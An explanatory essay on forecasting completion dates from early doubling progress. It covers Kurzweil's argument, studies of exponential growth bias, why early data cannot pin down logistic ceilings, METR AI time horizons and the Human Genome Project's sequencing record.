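# When doubling-time extrapolations from early partial progress predict completion

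## The argument from a small fraction done to a finish date

The doubling argument predicts when a project will finish from the fraction done and the doubling time. The fraction done is the amount achieved so far divided by the amount that counts as complete, and the doubling time is how long the amount achieved takes to double. If growth continues as before, these two numbers give the number of doublings still needed and the date of completion. People have applied the argument to the sequencing of the human genome, solar power and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The conclusion is often surprising because it puts completion only a few years away for a project that seems hardly to have started.

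### The calculation

Let f be the fraction done and T the doubling time. After a further t years the fraction done will be f × 2^(t/T). The project is complete when that expression equals 1, which gives

t = T × log₂(1/f).

The number of doublings remaining is log₂(1/f), where f is the fraction done. At 1% done, that is log₂(100), or about 6.6, so if the quantity doubles every year, completion is about 6.6 years away. Seven full doublings would take 1% to 128%, which is why popular versions of the argument use seven years.

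The rival, straight-line estimate assumes the same amount of progress every year. A quantity that doubled to 1% in the past year rose by half a percentage point, and at that pace the other 99 points would take 198 years. Using the average pace over the project's whole life can give an even longer estimate: if the first 1% took seven years, the rest would take 693. These straight-line estimates are 30 and about 100 times as long as the doubling estimate.

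If the completed share starts at 1% and doubles every year, it reaches 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64% over the next six years, and 100% before the end of the seventh. A correct forecast of the finish date will look wrong for most of that time, because about two thirds of the work is still left after five years and the final doubling supplies half of the total.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

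The argument's best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist. In *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, he used the fact that seven doublings take 1% past 100% to explain how the Human Genome Project, planned to take 15 years, finished two years early after a slow start. He also predicted from a two-year doubling time that solar power could meet all energy needs within 20 years.

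Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the general theory behind such forecasts. He argued that most forecasters hold an "intuitive linear" view, projecting the recent pace of change forward, because a short stretch of an exponential curve (one that multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time) looks like a straight line. In an interview with the Computer History Museum (2013), he also said that the brain evolved to make linear predictions, and noted that thirty steps of one make thirty, while thirty doublings make a billion.

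Kurzweil attributes exponential progress to feedback, because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. In his model of computing, computing power per dollar is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. He added that spending on computers also rises exponentially, which shortens the doubling time and makes the growth superexponential. As evidence he plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. Their speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. A quantity's driver is whatever makes it double, whether that is its own output, rising spending or falling cost.

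Kurzweil held that any one technology follows an S-shaped path, usually modeled as a logistic curve. Growth starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. He claimed that a new technology takes over when an old one nears its ceiling, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and that the broader quantity, computing power per dollar, keeps growing.

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a discussion of his 2005 book, raises an obvious objection to that claim: Kurzweil seems to have picked his examples, and plenty of technologies have not behaved that way. Readers who commented on the review offered drug discovery, construction costs and the speed of crewed aircraft, a record that had stood since 1976. The objection weakens the case for a universal law, but it does much less to weaken any single doubling argument, which needs one quantity to keep doubling only a limited number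 of times, 6.6 in the standard example. Someone can therefore reject Kurzweil's law and still accept a particular forecast, and accepting the law would not show that a successor technology will keep a particular quantity doubling.

### Experiments on exponential growth

The argument's best support against intuition comes from psychology experiments in which people underestimated exponential growth. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, trace this research to an experiment published in 1975 by Wagenaar and Sagaria, who showed people an air pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. The experimenters asked some participants for the level five years later and others for the year in which the index would reach 25,000, if nothing was done to stop it. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so it would reach roughly 22,000 after five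 more years. In some conditions, 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two thirds were below a tenth of it. Neither drawing the series as a curve nor asking for year-by-year estimates improved the results.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, described the error with a simple model. Most people extrapolated as if the exponent were about a fifth of its true size when they saw numbers, and a twenty-fifth when they saw a graph. With a fifth of the exponent, and ignoring the model's second correction term, the pollution index would grow by 22% a year and reach about 400, which is less than the 613 predicted by a straight line through the last two points.

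The 1975 experiment had flaws. Teichman and Zamir report Hanjo Hamann's point that the printed numbers do not follow an exact exponential (7 is 2.3 times 3, while 20 is 2.9 times 7) and that air pollution need not grow exponentially. Participants who guessed low may have expected growth to slow. But a later experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers supports the same finding with a task closer to the doubling argument, because it had a visible end point. Small squares spread over a larger one on a screen, like duckweed over a pond, and participants predicted that the pond would be full later than it was.

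Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth*, asked people to estimate the real number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020. The average answers rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%.

More data does not reduce the error. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three, probably because people attend to the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as the points move closer together. Teichman and Zamir add that calculators made no difference in one study,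 and that raising the top reward for accuracy from $15 to $75 had no effect in another.

Changing the form of the question does help. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students falling series instead of rising ones, about a quarter of them extrapolated correctly, and those who had to name the year in which a level would be reached came close to the right date. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) found a much smaller bias when growth was stated as a doubling time than when the same growth was stated as a percentage rate. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* asks when the number of people infected will reach a million if it starts at 974 and either "grows by 9% per day" or "doubles every 8 days". With the second wording, the respondent can count ten doublings and multiply by eight. The doubling argument uses both aids, since it states growth as a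 doubling time and can be read as a falling series, in which the factor still missing goes from 100 to 50 to 25 and so on down to 1.

People sometimes overestimate exponential growth. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants underestimated growth on a linear axis but overestimated it on a logarithmic one, where each step up the scale multiplies the value. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that its 122 participants gave estimates close to the target on logarithmic axes. Charts of technological trends usually use logarithmic axes, so their readers may not need the correction that Kurzweil urges.

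The experiments also provide no evidence about whether a real project will keep doubling. In the extrapolation tasks, the psychologists told participants, in effect, that the growth would continue, and then marked their arithmetic. People are bad at that arithmetic, so a sceptic's feeling that 1% is nowhere near the end is poor evidence.

### How errors in the inputs move the date

The predicted date depends on the logarithm of f, so misjudging f by a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time, and misjudging it by a factor of ten moves the date by 3.3 doubling times. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so if the doubling time is three years instead of two, the wait is 50% longer.

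| Fraction done | Doublings remaining | Wait if T = 1 year | Wait if T = 2 years | Wait if T = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.6 | 7.6 years | 15.3 years | 22.9 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |
| 2% | 5.6 | 5.6 years | 11.3 years | 16.9 years |

Kurzweil relied on the first property when he noted that a hundredfold error in his estimate of the computing needed to match a brain would shift his dates by only about six years. This is correct as long as the doubling time is short and stays short. With a doubling time of three years, the same error would shift them by twenty years. Errors in the doubling time also matter more in earlier forecasts. A 10% error moves the date by two thirds of a doubling time at 1% done, and by twice as much at 0.01% done, when 13.3 doublings remain.

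### What the formula takes for granted

These figures all hold only if the growth rate is constant. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) argues that a doubling time describes only exponential growth, and that on any other curve it changes, so a projection from its current value is misleading. On a logistic curve, the doubling time lengthens as growth nears the ceiling. One way to find out how much this matters in practice is a hindcast, which compares a forecast made only from earlier data with what then happened.

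The formula also needs a known end point. A genome has a fixed length, but "all energy needs" grow while supply is catching up. If supply starts at 1% of demand and doubles every two years, it meets demand in 13.3 years if demand stays fixed, but in 14.8 years if demand doubles every twenty. For a goal as vague as "human-level" ability, there may be no agreed definition of 100%, and each doubling of the target adds one doubling time to the estimate.

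Finally, the numerator and the denominator must measure the same thing. Some commenters on the review of Kurzweil's book accused him of switching between the cost of solar power and the amount installed. A less obvious problem is that units that look equal may not be equally hard to add. The first 1% of a task may be the easy part, or it may include building the tools that make the rest easier.

### Why people now apply it to AI

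Some recent measurements of AI lend themselves to this argument. The most prominent is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. To estimate it, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

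The other measurement is a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that developers and researchers use to compare models. Scores are usually percentages, so people can easily take a score of 2% or 3% for the fraction of the work done. Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that scores get so close to the top that the test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

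A time horizon has no natural maximum, so a forecaster must choose the finish line. If it is one month of human work, about 160 hours, a model with a one-hour horizon has a fraction done of 1/160 and 7.3 doublings remaining. Those doublings would take 3.9 years at the long-run doubling time of 196 days that METR (2026) calculated, or 2.4 years at the four-month doubling time in some recent accounts. The starting level is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the 196-day rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of that analysis.

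Equal multiples of task length may not be equally difficult steps, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and concluded that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), again raise the question of what total the fraction is measured against. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations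 useful. A forecaster who wants to predict when AI research will be automated has to decide whether progress on tasks with checkable answers is a fraction of that goal or of a different one.

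## What the mathematics says: early data show the rate but not the end

A project whose progress doubles on schedule may be following an exponential curve or the early part of a logistic one, because the two are nearly identical at first. Early data therefore give a good estimate of the growth rate but a very poor estimate of when growth will stop.

### The exponential and the logistic curve

Exponential growth follows this equation:

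y′ = k × y, which gives y(t) = y₀ × e^(kt).

Here y₀ is the starting amount, y′ is the rate of increase, and k is the growth rate, which equals 0.693 divided by the doubling time. The logistic equation, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) write it in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, has an extra factor, the damping term, which shrinks as y approaches the ceiling L:

y′ = k × (1 − y/L) × y, which gives y(t) = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1) × e^(−kt)).

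When y is 1% of the ceiling, the damping term is 0.99 and growth is nearly exponential. At 10% of the ceiling, the relative growth rate is a tenth lower than at the start, and at 50% it is half its starting value. The halfway mark is the logistic curve's inflection point, where the amount added per year peaks.

Suppose a technology has a 1% share of its market, and the share at first doubles every two years. The table compares exponential growth with logistic growth that levels off at 100%.

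| Years from now | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 8% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 16% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 32% | 24.4% |
| 12 | 64% | 39.3% |
| 13.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 19.6 | – | 90% |
| 26.5 | – | 99% |

The logistic curve is only at 50% on the date the doubling argument predicts completion. It takes another six years to reach 90% and seven more to reach 99%, and it never quite reaches 100%.

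An observer would have trouble noticing the difference early enough. After six years the logistic is 6.5% below the exponential, but the observer has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. An exponential with a doubling time of 2.07 years matches the logistic at year 0 and year 6 and stays within 2% of it between them. Ordinary measurement error would hide a gap that small. The observer would conclude that growth was exponential and slightly slower than first thought, and would forecast completion after 13.7 years.

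### How far the ceiling is above the finish line

A ceiling does not always spoil the forecast, because its effect depends on how far it is above the finish line. The same example with different ceilings shows this.

| Ceiling | Level after 4 years | Level after 8 years | Reaches 100% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8% | 12.3% | never |
| 100% | 3.9% | 13.9% | never (99% after 26.5 years) |
| 110% | 3.9% | 14.1% | 20.2 years |
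| 200% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 15.3 years |
| 1,000% | 4.0% | 15.8% | 13.6 years |
| none | 4.0% | 16.0% | 13.3 years |

A market share cannot exceed 100%, but many other quantities can pass the level chosen as the finish line. If the ceiling is ten times that level, the logistic curve delays completion by less than four months. If it is twice that level, the delay is one doubling time. The doubling argument fails badly when the ceiling is below, at or just above the finish line. After four years, the readings in all six cases lie between 3.8% and 4.0%, but the completion times range from 13.3 years to never.

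### Why early data cannot identify the curve

The algebra behind this is short. Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, write the logistic curve as a / (1 + e^(−c(t − t₀))), where a is the ceiling, c the growth rate and t₀ the date of the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so the curve is approximately

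a × e^(−c·t₀) × e^(ct).

Early data determine c and the product a × e^(−c·t₀), but not a and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling a and moving the midpoint t₀ one doubling time later leaves the product and the early curve unchanged.

With perfect measurements, a logistic curve would still give itself away, because three exact readings are enough to work out its three parameters. Sandberg and colleagues prove that even this fails once the forecaster admits other S-curves. They replace the logistic damping term with a general function H(y), which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling:

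y′ = k × H(y) × y.

They use the example H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), where L is the ceiling. This function equals 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, so growth is exponential up to that point. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are therefore identical until they reach 0.5, half the lowest ceiling. Below that level, even infinitely many error-free readings would not show which curve the quantity was on. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable, meaning that different parameter values produce the same data.

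The finish date also depends on the shape of the slowdown, even when the ceiling is known. In the market-share example, a curve with this damping term and a ceiling of 100% reaches 99% after 17.9 years, compared with 26.5 years for the logistic curve.

Real processes can behave much as if they switched from free growth to damping at a single point, even if they may not literally do so. Sandberg and colleagues note that the first people to adopt a technology may differ from those who come later, in which case early sales contain no information about how the majority will respond. They also simulated two epidemics, each in a population made up of two groups with different immunity and incubation periods. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. If a forecaster assumes a logistic curve in such a situation, the definite ceiling they calculate will come from that assumption.

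### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

Simulations show how the error shrinks when the process really is logistic. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports a study with Alain Debecker in which they fitted logistic curves to about 35,000 sets of simulated S-curve data with random noise. They varied the noise and the portion of the curve that the data covered, and tabulated the uncertainty in each of the three parameters. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% in nine cases out of ten.

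Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, applied these tables to energy data:

| Series | Share of the curve covered | Error in the ceiling | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | 95% |
| World energy consumption | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| US oil from traditional methods | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |

The comparison is rough, because the confidence levels differ and the noise probably does too. The second column is also circular, because a forecaster must already know the ceiling to know that the data cover 30% of the curve, and here the ceiling comes from the fit. The error margins hold only if the process is logistic and stays on the same curve. That assumption failed for fracking. Using data up to 2018, Modis forecast that total US oil production would fall to 2.9 billion barrels in 2025, but production was about 4.8 billion in 2024.

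That forecast was too low, as such forecasts usually are. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, Modis warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. He recommends repeating the fit with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. This does not always work. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) reports that his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, although he had corrected for the bias.

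Sandberg and colleagues found a similar bias in a smaller test. They drew five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 88% of the true ceiling. When they supplied the correct growth rate, the average rose to 104%. This suggests that knowledge of the process helps, but the test made accurate estimates easier because the calculation initially treated all ceilings between zero and twice the true value as equally likely. The average of that range is the true ceiling, so the starting estimate was correct before any data were added.

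### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemiologists have daily counts and a good understanding of why infections grow, which most technology forecasters lack, but they still struggle to predict when growth will end. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied the first COVID-19 wave in Spain with a model in which people move in and out of confinement. They fitted it to data up to 29 March 2020, about three weeks before active cases peaked. The model matched the past well, but in 26% of the parameter sets that fitted the data, the lockdown brought infections to a peak, while in the other 74% it only slowed their growth.

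The peak came around 18 April. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, which changed the process the model described, so the date of the peak does not show that the 26% was wrong. Technology forecasters face the same difficulty when funding or policy changes after the forecast.

Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated complete, error-free data from their own model, using parameters under which the lockdown fails, and fitted the growing phase again. The calculation correctly gave a 97% probability that the lockdown would fail, but the possible paths still spread widely within a short time.

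They also showed that a slowdown does not always mean a peak is coming. In their model, the curve bends in much the same way whether a weak lockdown is moving growth from a fast exponential phase to a slower one or a strong lockdown is bringing it to a peak. Likewise, a doubling time that lengthens from two years to three may mean that growth is approaching a ceiling, or that it is changing to a slower rate that will last.

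Studies of other outbreaks found that estimates of an outbreak's final size settle only after the turning point has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, an analysis of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, detected three turning points 5 to 10 days after they happened. Its estimate of the final number of cases in the second wave was 223 with data up to 25 May, rose to 271 four days later, and settled near 249. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, likewise found that estimates of the final size converged once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

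A close fit to past data does not make a forecast of the final total reliable. Faranda and colleagues fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from March 2020, ending the data on a different day for each fit. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, yet the predicted totals depended heavily on the last data point. When they varied the last British data point at random, with a standard deviation of 20%, the forecasts spread so widely that they showed little more than that cases were growing exponentially.

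### Finish dates and slowdown dates

These results count equally against forecasters who extrapolate an early exponential to a finish date and sceptics who fit an S-curve to the same data to predict when growth will stop. Sandberg and colleagues noticed that early S-curve fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the inflection point close to the present. In one of their simulations, the estimated inflection date moved later as the forecast date did, until growth reached its actual inflection point.

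The published record contains many such errors. In *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020) estimated that US cases would end at about 1.76 million and reach 99% of that total by 16 July 2020. Sandberg and colleagues list this forecast as too optimistic, along with one of 14.12 million infections worldwide. The actual worldwide number was at least ten times that by 2021. Predictions of an imminent peak in world oil production have failed in the same way since the 1950s, even though oil is finite and the data are plentiful.

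In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, less than six months before the release of the newest model in their data. Their curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is only twice its value on that date. In November 2026, METR was still reporting exponential gains on some capabilities.

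The S-curve fit the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. However, METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable. They also accept that data alone cannot rule out either curve, so they add a causal argument that progress in base models leveled off, that training models to reason kept the trend going, and that growth will end unless new breakthroughs follow. That argument may be wrong, but a slowdown forecast needs this kind of explanation of what would run out.

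Predicting a finish date requires the opposite argument, a reason from outside the data to think the ceiling is well above the finish line. Without either argument, early data support only short forecasts. In the market-share example, the exponential and logistic curves differ by 3% after four years and 13% after eight, so a forecast of the next doubling or two hardly depends on which curve is right.

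### When the doubling time itself shrinks

Growth can also speed up. Suppose the first doubling takes T years and each later one takes a fixed proportion s less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

t = T × (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s.

With s = 10% and T = 2 years, the first three doublings take 2, 1.8 and 1.62 years. A negative s means each doubling takes longer than the last. The table gives the time to completion when T is 2 years.

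| Change in doubling time per doubling | Wait from 1% done | Wait from 0.01% done |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 17.7 years | 51.0 years |
| 5% longer | 15.3 years | 36.5 years |
| none | 13.3 years | 26.6 years |
| 5% shorter | 11.6 years | 19.8 years |
| 10% shorter | 10.1 years | 15.1 years |
| 20% shorter | 7.7 years | 9.5 years |

From 1% done, a 10% change in either direction moves the predicted completion date by three or four years. From 0.01% done, the same two assumptions predict completion in 15 years and 51 years.

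Early data barely constrain s. To estimate it, a forecaster has to compare growth in one period with growth in the next, which takes at least three readings. If the readings are one doubling time apart and each has a random error of 10%, the estimate of s has a standard error of about 35 percentage points, several times larger than the differences between the rows of the table. More frequent readings and more doublings reduce the error, but much of the growth may be over by the time the forecaster can tell an s of 5% from an s of 10%.

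If s stays above zero, the times for successive doublings add up to a finite total, T/s, so with T = 2 years and s = 10% the quantity would become infinite after 20 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites the best-known forecast of this kind. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. On their curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (s = 50%), and population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

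*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines AI systems that help to build their successors, and shows that if each generation takes some minimum time to train, growth can be superexponential but stays finite at every date. For a project that needs only 6.6 doublings, such a limit may matter little. In the last row of the table, requiring every doubling to take at least a year would delay completion from 7.7 years to about 8.5. The uncertainty about s is far more important.

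## The human genome project: a forecast that came true

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, began in 1990 and set out to read the roughly 3 billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA. It suits the doubling argument better than most projects because the genome's length is fixed and anyone could count the results laboratories deposited in public databases.

### Kurzweil's two versions

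According to Kurzweil (2007), scientists had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome by 1989. Seven and a half years into the 15-year project, they had collected 1%, and critics felt vindicated. Seven more doublings would bring the total to 100%, and Kurzweil wrote that "that is exactly what happened". In a 2008 article in The Christian Science Monitor, he also put the 1% mark at the halfway point, in the mid-1990s, and wrote that the total then doubled every year until the project finished two years early.

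These details are slightly inconsistent. If 1% came after 7.5 years and the total then doubled yearly, the project would have taken about 14 years. To finish in 13, the total would have had to double every ten months. Kurzweil also gave both versions after the project had ended, so neither is a forecast.

### What the databases show

The table uses a total of 3 billion bases. "Finished" sequence has no more than one error in 10,000 bases, and its gaps are closed as far as the methods allow. A "working draft" is rougher and has many gaps.

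| Date | Finished (million bases) | Share of 3 billion | Doubling time since the row above | Finished plus draft (million bases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1996 | about 30 | 1% | – | – |
| November 1997 | 80 | 2.7% | 9 months | – |
| September 1998 | 190 | 6.3% | 8 months | – |
| March 1999 | 260 | 8.7% | 13 months | over 480 |
| September 1999 | 429 | 14% | 9 months | 821 |
| March 2000 | 571 | 19% | 14 months | – |
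| June 2000 | about 720 | 24% | 10 months | about 2,600 |
| April 2003 | about 2,800 | 93% | 17 months | – |

The first figure comes from Human Genome News' *Ramping Up for Production Sequencing* (1996), which gave the total as "close to 1%". The second is from JASON (1997), a group of scientists that advises the US government, and the third is from *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence*, by the Sanger Centre and the Washington University Genome Sequencing Center (1998). The 1999 figures are from *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), and *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, by Collins (1999). The biologist Jared Roach made the March 2000 count from GenBank, the public sequence database, and explained his procedure in Strategic Genomics' *Methods*. For June 2000, the table uses converted percentages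 that Walgate's *Public or private?* reported from a press conference.

The last row is an estimate. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*, the 2003 sequence covered 99% of the gene-containing part of the genome, which is about nine tenths of the whole. That gives about 2.8 billion bases, close to the 2.85 billion that Roach recorded in May 2004 in Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?*

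Finished sequence doubled 6.5 times in the 77 months from late 1996 to April 2003, or once every 11.8 months. Starting from 1% in late 1996, a yearly doubling puts completion in the summer of 2003, and the official announcement came in April of that year. On this measure, Kurzweil's arithmetic was right to within a few months, although the project reached 1% after about six years, not seven and a half.

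Growth was much less smooth than the average suggests. Some of the variation comes from how the sequence was counted. The March 1999 figure, for example, covers only the pilot projects, so it may be too low, which would make growth look too slow in the interval before it and too fast in the interval after. Combining the two intervals gives a doubling time of about ten months. But the slowdown at the end is too large to be a counting error. Finished sequence doubled about every nine and a half months until June 2000, and the last two doublings took 17 months each. Doublings were faster than Kurzweil's schedule at first and slower toward the end.

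The total including draft sequence grew from 821 million bases in September 1999 to 85% of the genome by 8 May 2000, according to the Sanger Institute's *Public Consortium Launches Final Phase of Human Genome Sequencing* (2000). That is a doubling every four to five months. The draft grew this quickly because of a late and deliberate scale-up, whereas the finished sequence grew at a roughly steady yearly rate. The draft supplied much of the material that the laboratories finished over the next three years.

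### What drove the scale-up

In its first five years, the project hardly tried to sequence human DNA in bulk. It spent its money on chromosome maps, software, machines, and practice with smaller genomes such as those of yeast and a worm. In *The Common Thread*, his memoir of running the Sanger Centre in Britain, Sulston (2002) recalls that the public databases held less than 1% of the genome at the end of 1994, and most of that was copies of gene fragments. The figure was low partly because the project had scheduled bulk sequencing for later, so a critic who divided 1% by the years elapsed was including years when hardly anyone was attempting it.

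Large-scale work began with pilot projects. In April 1996, NHGRI's *Pilot Study Explores Feasibility of Sequencing Human DNA* (1996) announced $60 million over three years for six American centers. They were to sequence about 3% of the genome in the first two years. When the pilots ended in March 1999, NHGRI awarded three American centers $81.6 million for full-scale sequencing, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre for the next 12 months.

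Sequencing also became cheaper. JASON reported that the best laboratories spent about 50 cents per finished base in 1997. The average in the pilot projects was 20 to 30 cents by March 1999, and the cost was under 9 cents by November 2002. Over the same five years, world capacity rose from about 100 million to more than 1,400 million bases a year. This fourteenfold rise, combined with a fivefold or sixfold fall in cost per base, implies that annual spending on production rose about two and a half times. The estimate is rough because it compares the best laboratories in 1997 with the whole project in 2002, but it suggests that cheaper sequencing contributed more to the growth in capacity than larger budgets did.

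New machines account for part of the fall in cost. They separated DNA fragments in thin capillaries, which took far less labor than the slabs of gel that technicians had to prepare and load for older sequencers. In *The Human Genome Project* (2003), Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who had managed the effort, recalled that the capillary machines performed poorly for their first few months in 1999. By January 2000 the project's 20 centers were together reading 1,000 bases a second around the clock, compared with about 1,000 a day at the best-equipped laboratories in the mid-1980s.

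Celera Genomics was founded in May 1998 to sequence the genome by 2001. *Data Mining and the Human Genome* (Joyce, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2000) describes its plan to run 230 capillary machines, each able to produce 480,000 bases of raw sequence a day. The public project's leaders, who had been aiming for 2005, feared that scientists would have to pay for access to Celera's sequence. In October 1998 they moved the finish to 2003 and promised a draft by the end of 2001, and in March 1999 they moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* (Russo) reports that Robert Waterston, who ran the Washington University center, later told a meeting of geneticists that the project had sped up because of the new machines and Celera.

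Collins and colleagues report that before 1999, centers that tried to raise production more than twofold or threefold in a year nearly always failed, which helps explain why the doubling time was near a year. Twofold annual growth means doubling every 12 months, and threefold means doubling every 7.6 months. The doubling times for finished sequence up to 1998 are close to the fast end of that range, so the laboratories may have been growing about as fast as they could hire, train and reorganize. The draft required a tenfold increase within months, which the centers managed partly because a draft needed less of the slow, skilled work of closing gaps and checking errors.

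### What an observer could have known in 1997

In November 1997 the finished total was 80 million bases, half of it from the previous six months. The total still had to grow 37.5-fold, or double 5.2 times, to reach completion. An observer could have drawn very different conclusions from those numbers.

| Method of forecasting in November 1997 | Predicted finish |
|---|---|
| Same amount every year as in the latest six months | 2034 |
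| Official target | 2005 |
| Doubling every 12 months | early 2003 |
| Doubling every 9 months, the rate of the past year | late 2001 |
| Doubling every 6 months, the rate of the past half-year | mid-2000 |

Assuming yearly doubling gives the most accurate forecast, but the latest data showed faster growth. Extrapolating that growth would have put completion one and a half to three years too early, still far closer than the straight-line forecast, which was three decades too late. Because only 5.2 doublings remained, even a doubling time of 18 months would have led to completion in 2005, as planned.

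It was less clear whether growth would continue at all. JASON calculated that capacity had to double every 18 months for seven years to meet the 2005 target, and reported that most observers thought this would take significant advances in technology. None of the alternatives to gel sequencing looked ready for a large scale-up. *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* acknowledged in 1998 that costs had fallen more slowly than the two centers had predicted.

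That same year, Roach, who had been counting the sequence as it arrived, bet his fellow genome scientist Trey Ideker on how much finished sequence would exist at the end of 2005. As they recorded in Strategic Genomics' *When will the human genome project be complete?*, Ideker would pay $1 if the total was below 2.6 billion bases, and Roach would pay $3 if it was above 2.8 billion. They set the terms to match their shared view of the odds, so they thought a total below 2.6 billion was about three times as likely as one above 2.8 billion. The total was about 2.86 billion, so Roach paid Ideker.

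The people with the most experience of production were more confident. In 1994 Waterston sent Sulston a plan for their two laboratories to sequence 200 million bases a year each, when they were producing ten million or fewer. With a third group, they would cover the genome in five years from 1996, using existing methods, at around ten cents a base. Sulston writes that colleagues found no fatal flaw in the plan, though they worried about the supply of mapped DNA. But the US reviewers of one of Waterston's grant proposals had not believed his methods would work on human DNA.

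An observer in 1997 therefore had good reasons to expect continued growth. Congress had authorized funding through 2005, the pilot projects were meant to prepare for a scale-up, and the two most productive laboratories had a detailed plan that required no new invention. Nobody could have foreseen Celera, and the success of the capillary machines was uncertain. Those two developments probably explain why the project finished in 2003 instead of 2005, but it isn't clear that the project needed them to finish.

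### Draft, finished and gapless sequences

The project had more than one finish line, and the choice moves the date by more than two decades.

| Version | Date | What it contained | Years after 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working draft | June 2000 | 87% of the genome, with 24% at finished quality | 3.6 |
| Finished sequence | April 2003 | 99% of the gene-containing part, or about 92% of the whole | 6.4 |
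| Gapless sequence | 2022 | every base of one genome without a Y chromosome | 25 |

President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair celebrated the draft in June 2000. Walgate reports that at the London press conference that day, a television reporter asked why the scientists had not waited until they finished.

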